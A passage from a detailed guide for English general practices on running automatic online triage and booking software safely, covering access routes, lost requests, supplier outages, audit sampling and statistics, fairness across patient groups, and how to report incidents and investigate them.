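A patient who thinks the appointment is too late should be able to say so on the confirmation screen, whether or not the law gives them a right to have a person reconsider the decision. The message should go to staff rather than back to the software, because asking the same questions again will probably produce the same rating.

HSSIB's report shows how a practice can misread a second request. A patient who had found a skin problem told the practice online about a history of skin cancer, and a GP made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate at that point. When the problem got worse, the patient sent another request that described signs of a more aggressive cancer but did not repeat the history. Administrative staff assumed that the hospital was already following the patient up and rated the request as routine. Two weeks later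 a GP suspected the aggressive cancer and referred the patient urgently. The patient needed complex surgery.

People made that mistake, but software could repeat it by rating each request separately or treating the second as a duplicate of an existing booking. If a patient sends a new request about the same problem before the appointment, the software should send it to a clinician along with the earlier one.

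Some patients never reach the software. HSSIB heard from people who could not read the questions well enough, did not have a suitable device or could not afford internet credit. Some went to an emergency department instead, and others went without care. In several parts of the country, patients wrongly believed their practice no longer accepted phone calls or visits. According to NHS England, practices have had to keep both routes open throughout core hours since 2004.

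The phone and the front desk are also the main safeguard for people who do use the software. After GPs complained about urgent online requests, the health department said to Pulse that patients making such requests should be told to phone or attend in person. A practice that cuts its reception staff because automatic booking has reduced calls will weaken this safeguard.

A practice that keeps its phone line open should also hold back slots for people who phone or walk in, because software that books all weekend can fill Monday's diary before reception opens. Receptionists may also have to type these patients' answers into the software, which takes time. Payne and colleagues saw staff in some practices converting calls and visits into web forms.

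### Where requests get lost

In the 12 practices, receptionists, pharmacists, nurses and doctors all did triage, some in a shared room and some at home. They passed cases on through shared lists, internal messages, entries in the record and sticky notes. Patients with red-flag symptoms such as acute chest pain occasionally ended up in a queue for the next working day. Payne and colleagues attribute these delays to patients' limited knowledge of health, but they also happened because nobody checked the queue until the next day. Where a practice had handed triage to a call centre, staff who didn't know the practice could book patients with the wrong clinician.

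HSSIB saw administrators copying requests by hand from the online tool into the medical record, and found that several had gone into the wrong patient's notes. Shaw and colleagues call the work of moving a request between people and systems "triage choreography".

Automatic booking removes some of these steps for routine cases. Escalated cases still have to pass from one person to another, and delays matter most for them. GP Triage also offers duty lists shared between sites. These can spread the work, but staff at one site may assume a colleague at another has picked up a case.

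Simple record-keeping can stop escalated cases from being lost. The person who passes on a case remains responsible for it until a named person accepts it. Before closing, one member of staff compares the number of cases escalated that day with the number completed. If the software escalated 27 cases and staff completed 26, someone looks for the missing case before going home.

No one knows how often practices lose requests. Payne and colleagues' study was almost entirely qualitative. HSSIB found few formal reports of serious incidents, but staff described cases they had not reported. Neither source covered automatic booking.

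### When the software fails

GP Triage classes the inability to book urgent slots as a Severity 2 fault, below a complete outage. The company aims to acknowledge such a fault within two business hours and give a first response within one business day. That response need not be a repair, and the company says these targets are not guaranteed beyond its terms and conditions. But the contract requires the practice to deal with an urgent patient that day, and some urgent patients cannot wait an hour.

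Standard support runs from 9am to 5pm on weekdays. General practice opens at 8am, when demand is often heaviest, and closes at 6:30pm. If urgent booking fails at 4pm on a Friday, the company can acknowledge the problem as late as 10am on Monday, respond at 4pm that day, and still meet its targets. At the practice with nine truly urgent requests a day, several patients could need help before anyone at the company had looked into the fault.

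The same document contains another scale, on which anything with a "significant patient safety impact" is Priority 1. The document also provides for 24-hour on-call support for critical issues. A practice could reasonably argue that losing urgent booking is a safety problem and therefore Priority 1. It should get the supplier's written agreement to this before going live.

GP Triage has an availability target of 99.9 per cent, excluding planned maintenance. That allows about 43 minutes of unplanned downtime in a 30-day month, all of which could fall on one Monday morning. The software has no offline mode. It also depends on the practice's clinical system and the national identity database, so if either fails, it may be unable to book anyone even while running normally itself.

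A failure that nobody notices is more dangerous than an outage. The form might keep accepting requests while the bookings fail, and patients would assume someone was handling theirs. Staff can check for this by sending an urgent request from a test patient each morning before the phones open.

The manual procedure should name the person who can start it without waiting for the supplier. That person turns off automatic booking, and clinicians then read the requests and book patients by hand. The online form normally has to stay open, because NHS England lets practices close it during core hours only in exceptional circumstances and with the agreement of the local body that commissions their services. The BMA has asked for more freedom to suspend online tools briefly when a practice is overwhelmed, while keeping the phones and reception desk open.

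If the software fails for half a day and 150 requests arrive, reading them at two minutes each takes five hours, so one duty doctor can't do it. The practice needs to decide in advance whose routine clinics it will cancel. It should also rehearse sorting requests by hand, since staff who no longer do it every day will get slower at it.

### A request at 7.30pm on a Friday

A hypothetical 34-year-old man requests an appointment an hour after his practice closes. He has had a dull ache around his navel since the afternoon and doesn't feel like eating. He has no fever and has not vomited, so the software rates the request as routine and books him for 10.20 on Tuesday. He has appendicitis, and overnight the pain moves to the lower right of his abdomen and he starts vomiting.

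| Time | What happens | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 7.30pm | The software books Tuesday | Safety-netting advice in the confirmation |
| Saturday 2am | The pain moves and he vomits | He calls 111, or sends a new request that triggers a red flag |
| Saturday 9am | He is feverish and in bed | An automatic text asks whether he is better, the same or worse |
| Monday 8am | The practice opens | A clinician rechecks the weekend's bookings |
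| Tuesday 10.20am | His appointment | The GP examines him, if he comes |

At 2am the patient relies mainly on the confirmation message for guidance, so its wording matters. "Contact us if your symptoms get worse" sends him to a closed practice. A useful message would tell him to call 111 straight away, at any hour, if the pain moves, becomes severe or comes with fever or repeated vomiting, and not to wait for Tuesday. NHS 111 can then direct him to an emergency department or an out-of-hours doctor.

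Patients advised to call 111 may not do so. The patient in Norfolk who had been vomiting blood waited until Monday to tell anyone. A text on Saturday morning gives patients another chance to report their symptoms, but someone must be on duty to receive the reply if a patient answers "worse". The practice could arrange this with the local out-of-hours service. Otherwise, the text can only repeat the advice to call 111, and the practice will not know whether the patient followed it.

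The contract does little to make anyone look at his case on Monday. It requires the practice to tell him by the end of that day how and when it will deal with his problem, but the automatic confirmation on Friday evening arguably did that already. Rechecking is therefore up to the practice. Reading 60 weekend requests would take about two hours. A clinician should start with new symptoms that can worsen quickly, and phone those patients instead of rereading what they wrote on Friday. The call would come 54 hours after this man's pain moved, when his appendix might already have burst, but it could be soon enough for someone with a slowly spreading skin infection.

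If the patient does not turn up on Tuesday, he may have recovered, be in hospital or be too ill to travel. The receptionist should phone him that morning before marking the appointment as missed.

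## Auditing bookings that nobody reviewed

If the software books a man with appendicitis for Tuesday and surgeons operate on him on Saturday night, the practice's figures may record only a missed appointment. When staff review requests before booking, the ratings they change provide a record of possible software errors. Without that review, the practice has to look for errors in other ways.

Radiologists face the same problem with software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper on its possible use in the UK, points out that audits of discrepancies stop working once no radiologist takes part. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software reported as normal. The paper adds that relying on incident reports is probably not enough, because people seldom report problems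 with medical devices.

A practice can audit bookings in the same way, but with less information. An X-ray contains the same information a month later, whereas a patient's request contains only the answers to the questions the software asked. The practice also needs to know what the software did with those answers.

### What to log

| What to log | Detail needed | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
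| Answers | Every question shown, first and changed answers, free text, time taken | The software never asked about a key symptom |
| Access route | App, phone or front desk; who typed the answers; language used | A receptionist's paraphrase left out a symptom |
| Software version | Version of the questions and model, and the practice's settings that day | A fault began with an update |
| Urgency rating | The rating, the rule or probability behind it, and the threshold | The threshold was too high |
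| Slots offered | Every slot shown, and any earlier free slots that the settings held back | The rating was right but the slots were too late |
| Booking | The slot chosen, the service the patient was sent to, or the fallback rule used | The patient picked a later date than the rating allowed |
| Messages | Exact wording, delivery status and replies | The safety-netting advice never arrived |
| Later changes by staff | Who moved, upgraded or cancelled the booking, when and why | Staff quietly corrected a mistake |

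Practices will find the last row hardest to keep up. A receptionist who brings an appointment forward because the patient phoned in pain has corrected an error, but in the diary this looks the same as moving an appointment for someone who has to work that day. She needs a short list of reasons to choose from, including "needed to be seen sooner".

The practice also has to be able to export the log. If staff can open requests only one at a time on a dashboard, they can't draw a random sample from them. Stricter terms already apply to NHS Pathways, the software behind the 111 phone line. Its licence requires phone providers' systems to submit triage data in real time for quality monitoring, according to the *Urgent and Emergency Care Continuous Quality Improvement API*, a technical guide for developers. A practice could ask for a similar data feed in its contract with a supplier.

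### Reviewing a sample of cases

A computer should draw the sample at random from all cases the system completed automatically, including those where it sent the patient to a pharmacy or advised self-care. Staff who pick the cases tend to choose ones they remember. If the sample is 300 cases a month, reviewers should draw about 14 each working day instead of all of them at the end of the month, so that there is still time to bring forward an appointment that was booked too late.

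Two clinicians then read each request separately. They see the patient's answers and the medical record as it stood at the time, but not the software's rating, the appointment date or anything that happened later. Seeing the rating would invite automation bias, and knowing that the patient ended up in hospital would make the warning signs seem more obvious than they were. The software's questions may still reveal the rating, since a question about arm pain indicates that it was checking for a heart problem.

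Each clinician writes down the latest time by which someone should have assessed the patient, using a fixed scale such as within an hour, the same day, the next day, within five days, or later. The auditor then compares the time the clinicians agree on with the actual appointment and counts the booking as unsafe if the appointment was later. This definition also covers bookings where the software rated the patient's urgency correctly but the practice's settings offered no slot early enough. The auditor can then use the log to see whether the rating, the settings or the patient's choice of date caused the delay.

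Before trusting the result, the practice should check how well the two clinicians agree. Suppose they read 300 requests and both rate the same 12 as urgent, meaning that the patient needed care that day. Each also rates as urgent nine requests that the other does not. They agree on 282 of the 300 requests, or 94 per cent. Each rated 7 per cent of requests as urgent, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 87 per cent. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. Kappa is a fairer summary than 94 per cent, because the clinicians agreed on only 12 of the 30 patients whom at least one of them thought urgent.

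The clinicians discuss the other 18, and if they still differ, a third clinician decides without knowing who gave which rating. The audit should keep the original ratings and report both how many bookings were judged unsafe in the final decision and how many at least one reviewer thought unsafe. If the two totals are far apart, the scale probably needs clearer definitions, with examples.

Having two clinicians review the same 300 cases each month would take 100 hours at six reviews an hour, the maximum rate given for an assessor in the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Urgent and Emergency Care Clinical Audit Toolkit*. But that toolkit, which 22 services piloted in 2010, is for scoring whole consultations on up to 14 criteria, and rating the urgency of a written form is a smaller task. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 20 hours a month. If the second clinician read only a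 random third of the cases plus any that the first had judged unsafe, the total would fall to about 13.5 hours.

Even careful reviewers will miss errors like the heartburn case, in which nothing on the form suggested a heart problem. To find these errors, a clinician has to phone some of the sampled patients, perhaps 20 a month, and ask them about the problem from the start.

### How many cases to read

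A practice that reads 300 bookings and finds none unsafe cannot conclude that the system is safe. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 bookings. Surgeons had made similar claims about the safety of new operations when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

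If a proportion p of bookings is unsafe, a random sample of n contains no unsafe booking with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which the rule takes as the upper limit on p after a clean audit. For a sample of 300 bookings, the limit is 1 per cent, so a practice with 2,000 automatic bookings a month could have up to 20 unsafe ones each month and still get a clean audit. A statistics note from the University of York uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5 per cent, which raises the limit to 1.2 per cent, or 24 bookings a month.

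Both limits hold only if the reviewers would have recognised an unsafe booking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and for how long. The person running the audit can test the reviewers by slipping in a few old requests with a known urgent problem. If the reviewers miss half of them, a clean audit is much weaker evidence that the bookings were safe.

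The same formula gives the chance that a sample will contain at least one unsafe booking:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.5 per cent of bookings are unsafe, or ten a month in this practice. A monthly sample of 50 has a 22 per cent chance of including one, so nearly four audits in five would find nothing. A sample of 300 has a 78 per cent chance, and a 95 per cent chance takes 598 cases. (If exactly ten of one month's 2,000 bookings are unsafe, about 520 will do, because each case read leaves fewer unread.)

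Existing audit quotas are much smaller. The Royal College of General Practitioners recommends reviewing at least 1 per cent of each staff member's contacts, or four contacts, every quarter. For new staff, it recommends 2 per cent, or eight contacts. Badger, an out-of-hours GP provider, also has senior clinicians mark a sample of consultations every quarter (Badger, 2022). Small samples make sense for staff because reviewers are looking for individuals whose work is generally poor. If the practice treated its software as one member of staff, it would review 1 per cent of a quarter's 6,000 bookings, or 60 cases, and would have a 26 per cent chance of including an unsafe one. The new-staff rate would raise that chance to 45 per cent.

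A small practice that reads 50 cases a month would take a year to read 600. By then the software would have made about 120 unsafe bookings, probably under several versions. Twelve practices that use the same version could reach 600 in a month by reading 50 each and pooling the results. Pooling works well for finding faults in the software's questions, which affect every practice, but much less well for finding faults in one practice's own settings.

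### Reading more of the routine cases

A practice can also learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing which bookings to review. Under-triage is most dangerous among patients whom the software rated routine or suitable for self-care. A clinician will see a same-day patient within hours even if the software was wrong, but may not see a self-care patient at all. The audit should therefore include a higher proportion of routine and self-care patients than the bookings do. It still needs some same-day cases to measure over-triage and to find patients who should have gone straight to hospital.

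The table shows an invented month in which reviewers read 300 of 2,000 bookings.

| Software's outcome | Bookings | Cases read | Unsafe cases found | Bookings each case represents | Estimated unsafe bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Within five days | 500 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Routine | 900 | 150 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Pharmacy or self-care | 200 | 80 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
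| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 3 | | 11 |

The reviewers found three unsafe cases in 300, or 1 per cent, which would mean 20 unsafe bookings in the month. That estimate is too high because they deliberately read a larger share of the groups where they expected errors. To correct for this, the practice weights each unsafe case by the number of bookings it represents. The one unsafe routine case represents six bookings and the two unsafe self-care cases together represent five, so the corrected estimate is 11 unsafe bookings, or 0.55 per cent.

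The estimate is rough, because one unsafe case in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 per cent, or about 33 unsafe bookings among the routine ones alone. The self-care finding is probably more useful than the total. Two errors in 80 cases give the practice a reason to look closely at who receives that advice, and a simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 30 such patients.

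### Checking what happened to patients

Case review covers a sample, but a practice can check some outcomes for every patient. The easiest check is to ask the clinician who sees the patient whether the appointment should have been sooner, at about this time, or later. This takes a few seconds and covers every appointment that patients keep, so it can catch errors too rare to appear in a sample. It will miss people whom the software sent elsewhere, and it may miss patients who were very ill when they booked but better by the time they were seen.

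The practice can also count patients who contact it again about the same problem before the appointment or within a week of self-care advice. Some will be sicker, and others will only want a different time. Complaints reveal some errors that no other check would find, but few patients complain, and those who don't know that software chose their appointment may not realise they have reason to.

Emergency department attendance within 24 hours is the most tempting measure because hospitals already record it. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) used it to examine 98,946 calls to NHS 111. Call handlers with no clinical training first used software to help them rate how urgent each problem was. Clinicians, typically nurses, then rang the patients back and rated the urgency again using different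 software. The researchers linked the calls to hospital records to see who attended an emergency department or was admitted within 24 hours of the second rating.

The counts in the paper produce the following table for the clinicians, taking "care within two hours" as an urgent rating.

| Clinician's rating | Attended an emergency department | Did not attend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care within 2 hours | 9,188 | 10,796 | 19,984 |
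| Less urgent | 9,581 | 69,381 | 78,962 |
| Total | 18,769 | 80,177 | 98,946 |

Of the 18,769 patients who went to hospital, the clinicians had rated 9,188 as urgent, a sensitivity of 49 per cent. Of the 80,177 who did not, the clinicians had rated 69,381 as less urgent, a specificity of 87 per cent. The call handlers had rated 70,428 of the same patients as needing care within two hours, and 14,616 of those went to hospital. They identified more of the patients who went to hospital, with a sensitivity of 78 per cent, but did so by rating most callers as urgent, so their specificity was only 30 per cent.

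A sensitivity of 49 per cent clearly doesn't mean that clinicians missed half the emergencies. About two-thirds of the people who attended an emergency department went home without being admitted, and many of them probably didn't need to be there. Others had been told to see a doctor within six hours, and that doctor may have sent them to the emergency department. If "urgent" includes care within six hours, the clinicians' sensitivity rises to 80 per cent for the same decisions.

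For potential under-triage, Sexton and colleagues therefore used two narrower definitions, both limited to patients whom the clinician had rated less urgent than "within six hours". The first covers the 493 patients whom emergency staff then classed as needing immediate or very urgent care, and the second covers the 1,477 who were admitted to hospital within 24 hours. In total, 1,725 patients met at least one definition.

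Those 1,725 are 1.7 per cent of all calls, and the 493 are 16 per cent of the patients whom emergency staff classed as needing immediate or very urgent care. An audit of automatic booking should report both percentages, because a supplier will prefer the first, which sounds reassuring.

Even the narrower definitions include patients whom the clinicians rated correctly. Of the 1,477 admitted, 63 per cent left hospital within a day, and 66 of those had planned admissions. Some patients may have got worse after the call and followed the clinician's advice to go to hospital if that happened. Others may have gone about a different problem. Emergency departments also vary in how they rate urgency, and much of the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients and staff behaved unusually.

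Hospital records can also hide errors. The software is counted as correct if a patient who should have gone to hospital stays at home in pain, or if a man with appendicitis doesn't go until 25 hours later. For automatic booking, the practice should count attendances up to the date of the appointment as well as those in the first 24 hours. The measure can also make cautious software look more accurate than it is, because patients who are told to go to an emergency department often do, and their attendance then counts as a correct prediction.

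For these reasons, an emergency attendance should prompt a case review rather than count as an error. The error rate should be estimated from the random sample alone, since adding these cases would inflate it. Reviewers should still rate each case without knowing the outcome, which is easier if the person running the audit mixes the two sets before handing them out.

In the 111 study, the odds of potential under-triage, judged by admission, were 66 per cent higher for calls under five minutes than for those lasting 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because clinicians had skipped some of the software's questions. A practice could therefore check forms that patients finished unusually fast. The odds varied most between clinicians, differing about 16-fold across the middle 95 per cent of them. Automatic booking removes that source of variation, but errors could vary similarly between software versions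 or between practices' settings.

A practice can search its own records for letters from emergency departments, but the letters may arrive late or lack detail. Linking records nationally would be more reliable. According to its *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators*, NHS England already monitors data that link 111 calls with later activity. It could do the same for automatic bookings if suppliers sent it the logs.

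### Comparing groups of patients

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high one in a particular group. Alamoudi and colleagues show this with invented figures for patients who needed urgent care. The software identifies 180 of 200 white patients from the least deprived areas, or 90 per cent, but only 55 of 80 minority ethnic patients from the most deprived areas, or 69 per cent. For two groups in between, the rates are 83 and 78 per cent. Overall, the software identifies 455 of 550 patients, or 83 per cent.

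One example rule in the article is to investigate if sensitivity in any group falls below 80 per cent, or if the gap between the best and worst groups exceeds five percentage points. Overall sensitivity is 83 per cent, but two of the four groups fall below 80, and the gap is 21 points. Although the numbers are small, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 58 to 78 per cent for the worst group and about 85 to 93 per cent for the best.

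Most practices would have far less data. If 3 per cent of requests are truly urgent, a practice with 2,000 requests a month needs about nine months to receive 550 urgent ones, and it would have to identify them all. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 40 of the 300 sampled patients needed an interpreter and none had an unsafe booking, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 7.5 per cent. The practice can read more cases from small groups, weight them as before, and pool results with other practices.

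The comparisons should at least cover age, language, disability, ethnicity and access route. Bookings can go wrong differently for each group. A patient with a learning disability may pick the first answer to every question, and someone writing in a second language may call chest tightness "pressure". Access route matters because a receptionist who types in a caller's answers also decides how to word them. People who phone may be older and sicker than those who use the app, so auditors should compare patients whom reviewers judged equally urgent. Otherwise, a difference in health could look like a fault in the software.

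Sampling cases by age needs particular care when an audit covers safeguarding. The Royal College of General Practitioners says auditors often can't tell from the notes whether someone missed a case of possible abuse. It suggests reading a set number of cases involving children under 1, under 5 and under 16, and people over 70, but warns that this could overlook domestic violence among adults outside these age groups.

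### Longer waits from no-show predictions

Some unfairness won't show up in urgency ratings. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. They found that the best available scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer in the waiting room.

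A learned model predicts how likely each patient is to attend, and a second program arranges the schedule to keep waiting, idle time and overtime low. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five patients and four half-hour slots. One slot has to take two patients, and the most efficient choice is the two who are least likely to come. If both come, one waits half an hour, and the patient in the next slot may wait too. The methods did not use race as a reason to make anyone wait. But even if the predictions are accurate, Black patients get these slots more often, because missed appointments are linked to low income, which in the United States is linked to race.

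The researchers compared four remedies with the standard method.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | About 30% | None |
| Make no individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Remove social and economic data, such as postcode and employment | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of whichever individual patient would wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |

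Removing the social and economic data left a third of the gap, because a patient's history of missed appointments still carried much of the same information. The remedy that worked best explicitly used race. A practice that doesn't record ethnicity couldn't apply that remedy or even detect the problem.

The study measured minutes spent in an American waiting room, so its figures should not be applied to the days English patients wait for a GP appointment. But an English practice could create a similar problem if its booking software began to predict missed appointments. Every patient could have the correct urgency rating while some groups repeatedly got the worst slots, so reviewers would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the practice would have to compare the slots offered to patients with the same rating, which is another reason to log those slots.

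### Charting results and deciding when to stop

One month's audit gives little evidence of whether the system is getting worse. Hospitals that monitor AI do so with control charts, which plot a result over time and mark the range expected from chance. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that checks daily for technical failures and weekly for slower changes, with limits based on earlier data.

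The quickest chart for a practice counts the software's same-day bookings each week and needs no case review. If the software makes 460 bookings a week and normally rates 20 per cent as same-day, the count should be about 92. Chance alone would rarely take it below 66 or above 118, which are three standard deviations either side of 92. If it drops to 50 in the week after an update, someone should find out why before the next audit. Winter illness can also push the count outside these limits, so a breach should be investigated but does not prove a fault.

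Charting unsafe bookings is harder because there are so few. Suppose the monthly review of 300 cases, drawn in the same proportions each time, finds an average of 1.5 unsafe bookings. The usual limit of three standard deviations would raise an alarm at six. If the error rate doubled, the average would be three, and it would take about a year to see a month with six or more.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, responds sooner because it adds up small excesses. Each month the practice adds the number of unsafe bookings found to a running total and subtracts an allowance of two. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches five. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that researchers have used such charts to monitor the performance of AI.

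| Month | Unsafe bookings found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 |
| February | 2 | 0 |
| March | 1 | 0 |
| April | 3 | 1 |
| May | 4 | 3 |
| June | 3 | 4 |
| July | 4 | 6 |

No single month reaches six unsafe bookings, but by July the total has passed five. With these settings, the chart would detect a doubling of the error rate after about five months on average, and would give a false alarm about once in eight years if nothing had changed. Five months is a long time, so the practice also needs the weekly chart and the question to clinicians.

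If the software was unsafe from the start, a chart with limits based on past results will show that as normal. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, says that the thresholds for action should be clinically relevant and set in advance. The practice therefore has to decide what rate of unsafe bookings it would accept, as well as check whether the rate has changed. It should decide before the first audit, because after a bad month that also had fewer calls and shorter waits, it will be easy to find reasons to carry on.

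*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate levels for warning and for stopping. For automatic booking, a running total of three could be the warning, and reviewers would then read another 100 cases that don't count toward the chart. At five, the practice would return routine and self-care outcomes to review before booking. If reviewers agree that a patient needed care the same day and the software booked a later appointment, the practice should return that type of request to review at once, as in the staged start, whatever the running total, while it investigates the incident.

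A missed audit should also trigger suspension. If the reviewing clinicians are too busy for two months in a row, the practice has no current evidence that its bookings are safe, and the running total will look reassuring only because nobody has updated it. The practice also needs enough staff to review requests during a suspension. At 2,000 bookings a month, reading every request before booking would take a clinician more than three hours each working day, and a practice that has assigned that time to other work will be reluctant to switch the software off.

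## Incidents, software changes and responsibility for harm

A practice may hear about an unsafe booking from another service before its own audit finds it. *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a Pulse article funded by the Medical Defense Society, describes a case in which an AI triage system gives a patient who needs urgent care a routine GP appointment in a week's time. The patient later contacts the out-of-hours service in distress. The article does not name the illness or describe what happens next.

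Suppose a 44-year-old woman has had back pain for months. On Monday she tells the practice's software that the pain is worse, and it books her for the following Monday without asking about numbness between her legs, which began the day before. On Thursday night she can't pass urine and calls the out-of-hours service. She has cauda equina syndrome, in which pressure on nerves at the base of the spine can permanently damage control of the bladder and bowel. Surgeons operate on Friday morning.

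### The first day

The practice receives the out-of-hours report at 8am on Friday. Its first job is to check that she is getting treatment, which here takes one phone call to the hospital. This check depends on someone with clinical training reading the report. *Mark Simpson* (Wilson, 2026), a coroner's report on preventing future deaths, describes a 59-year-old man who told NHS 111 that he had been having chest pain for about seven hours. At his practice, a member of staff with no medical qualification read the 111 report, but no GP saw it and nobody added it to his record. He died of heart disease a month later.

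Staff then export everything the software logged about the woman's request before anyone changes a setting. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on AI in September 2026. It advises organisations to keep records of which version of a tool they were using at any time, since this may be crucial to defending a claim. If the software updates itself, as GP Triage does, the practice should ask the company the same day to keep a working copy of Monday's version.

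The same fault may have affected other patients. If the software makes 460 bookings a week and its last update was three weeks ago, it has made 1,380 bookings since. Suppose 60 were for back pain, and 20 of those patients are still waiting for their appointments. A clinician phones these 20 first, which takes two hours at six minutes each, and then spends 80 minutes checking the records of the other 40. If nobody knows when the fault began, the search has to go back further.

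Restricting the software takes minutes and shouldn't wait for the search to finish. Under the rule for suspending a type of request after an unsafe booking, staff immediately resume reviewing back pain requests before they are booked. But on Friday morning the practice doesn't know whether the fault affects only back pain. If the software skips questions whenever a patient describes a long-standing problem, it could also miss a change in someone's chronic headaches. Until the supplier can explain the error, it would be safer for staff to review every request about a new or worsening symptom.

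The practice also has to tell the woman what happened. Healthcare providers in England have a legal duty, called the duty of candour, to be open with patients after serious harm. The practice should tell her that software chose her appointment and that nobody there read her answers first, because she may well assume that a doctor did. It can apologise straight away, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

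### What to report, and to whom

The practice should send separate reports, because each recipient can do something different with them.

| Recipient | What the practice sends | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Her answers, the software version, the rating, the practice's settings, the slots offered and the eventual diagnosis | Reproduce the fault, correct it and warn other practices |
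| Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices | The product, manufacturer and version, what the software did and the harm that followed | Compare the case with others and question the manufacturer |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events, the NHS's national incident-recording service | The whole sequence, including any failure by staff or fault in the practice's settings | Look for patterns across the NHS, whether or not a device was at fault |
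| NHS Resolution | Early notice that the patient may bring a claim | Advise the practice and prepare a response |

The supplier needs the practice's report quickly so that the manufacturer can act on the incident. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, the manufacturer or its appointed representative must notify the MHRA of serious incidents. If one company sells the booking platform and another makes the medical device inside it, as with GP Triage and Infermedica, the practice should write to both.

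The MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* describes indirect harm as the most probable result of software incidents, and treats events that may cause it as reportable. For example, if a wrong rating made an urgent patient wait a week, the manufacturer would have to report the incident even if the direct cause of injury was pressure on a nerve. Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025) gives a limit of two days for reporting a public health threat and ten days for certain unexpected events.

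Under the rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, the manufacturer must report a serious incident, investigate it, give the MHRA its conclusions and take any corrective action needed, as *Information on how AI is used in Health* sets out. If, for safety reasons, it corrects a device already in use, it must send affected customers a field safety notice. This notice may be the first sign to other practices running the same version that their own back pain patients need checking.

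Manufacturers must also report significant increases in incidents that are too minor to report one by one. Suppose a company normally hears of eight patients a month who got a late appointment but recovered anyway. If the number rose to 20 after an update, the company should notice before anyone is seriously harmed, provided practices have been reporting the harmless cases to it.

These duties cover medical devices, and GP Triage maintains that its booking layer is not one. If the module had correctly rated the woman as urgent and the booking layer had then offered her next Monday, the company could argue that no device had failed. The fault would still belong in the hazard log and in the NHS incident service, but the manufacturer might never report it to the MHRA. A practice can send a Yellow Card anyway and let the MHRA decide whether the product falls within its remit.

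### Published incidents

No published coroner's report or national safety investigation appears to concern automatic booking. This is weak evidence of safety, because few practices use automatic booking and HSSIB found that general practice under-reports incidents. Staff may also fail to recognise a software error. HSSIB saw several online consultation tools that used AI to advise on triage, and staff had a mixed understanding of what the AI did and how accurate it was. A receptionist who doesn't know that software set the urgency will record the incident as a late appointment or not record it at all. In 2024, HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of these tools.

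The published death closest to this subject involved an electronic request that went unanswered for three days. In *Allan Hamilton*, the coroner Mutch (2024) reports that Hamilton emailed his practice on 14 November 2023 to say he was having difficulty breathing. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. By 19 November he had died of pneumonia. Mutch found that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he wrote. The practice had no system for tracking emails and no clear way of triaging them.

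Automatic booking might have saved him. Software would have replied within minutes, perhaps with advice to call 999, and would have kept a record of the request. But the inquest also heard evidence that electronic contact is only effective with regular checks, an audit trail and "effective triage by medically qualified members of the team". A practice that books automatically can produce the audit trail, but it would have to explain to a coroner why no medically qualified person did the triage.

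### Finding the cause and restarting

To investigate the back pain case, the supplier re-enters the woman's answers in Monday's version and then in the previous one. Suppose the older version asks about numbness and bladder control, but Monday's version skips both questions if the patient says the pain has lasted more than six weeks. The supplier had shortened the questionnaire because patients were giving up on it.

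This explains the wrong rating, but not why nothing else caught the problem. To learn that, the practice should find out whether the confirmation message mentioned numbness, whether she read it, and who at the practice knew about the update. In the delayed skin cancer case that HSSIB examined, the local investigator identified three contributors: the tool's questions, the way the tool showed the patient's history alongside other systems, and how the practice had fitted the tool into its work.

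Small practices may struggle to finish an investigation like this. Gomersal (2025), in *Mark Foster*, criticises a Cumbrian practice that had not completed its inquiry into a patient's death when the inquest ended 20 months later. The coroner was concerned that the practice had no robust method of investigating incidents. The death did not involve online triage, but a practice with that weakness couldn't safely run automatic booking. Such a practice should name an investigator who did not set up the software, and agree a completion date with the supplier.

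Before automatic booking resumes, the practice should identify the cause of the fault, test the correction and contact every patient the fault might have affected. The clinical safety officer and a GP partner should record their reasons for restarting. A supplier's message that it has "resolved" the issue isn't enough, because the correction also changes the software and could introduce a new fault.

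### When a change undoes earlier checks

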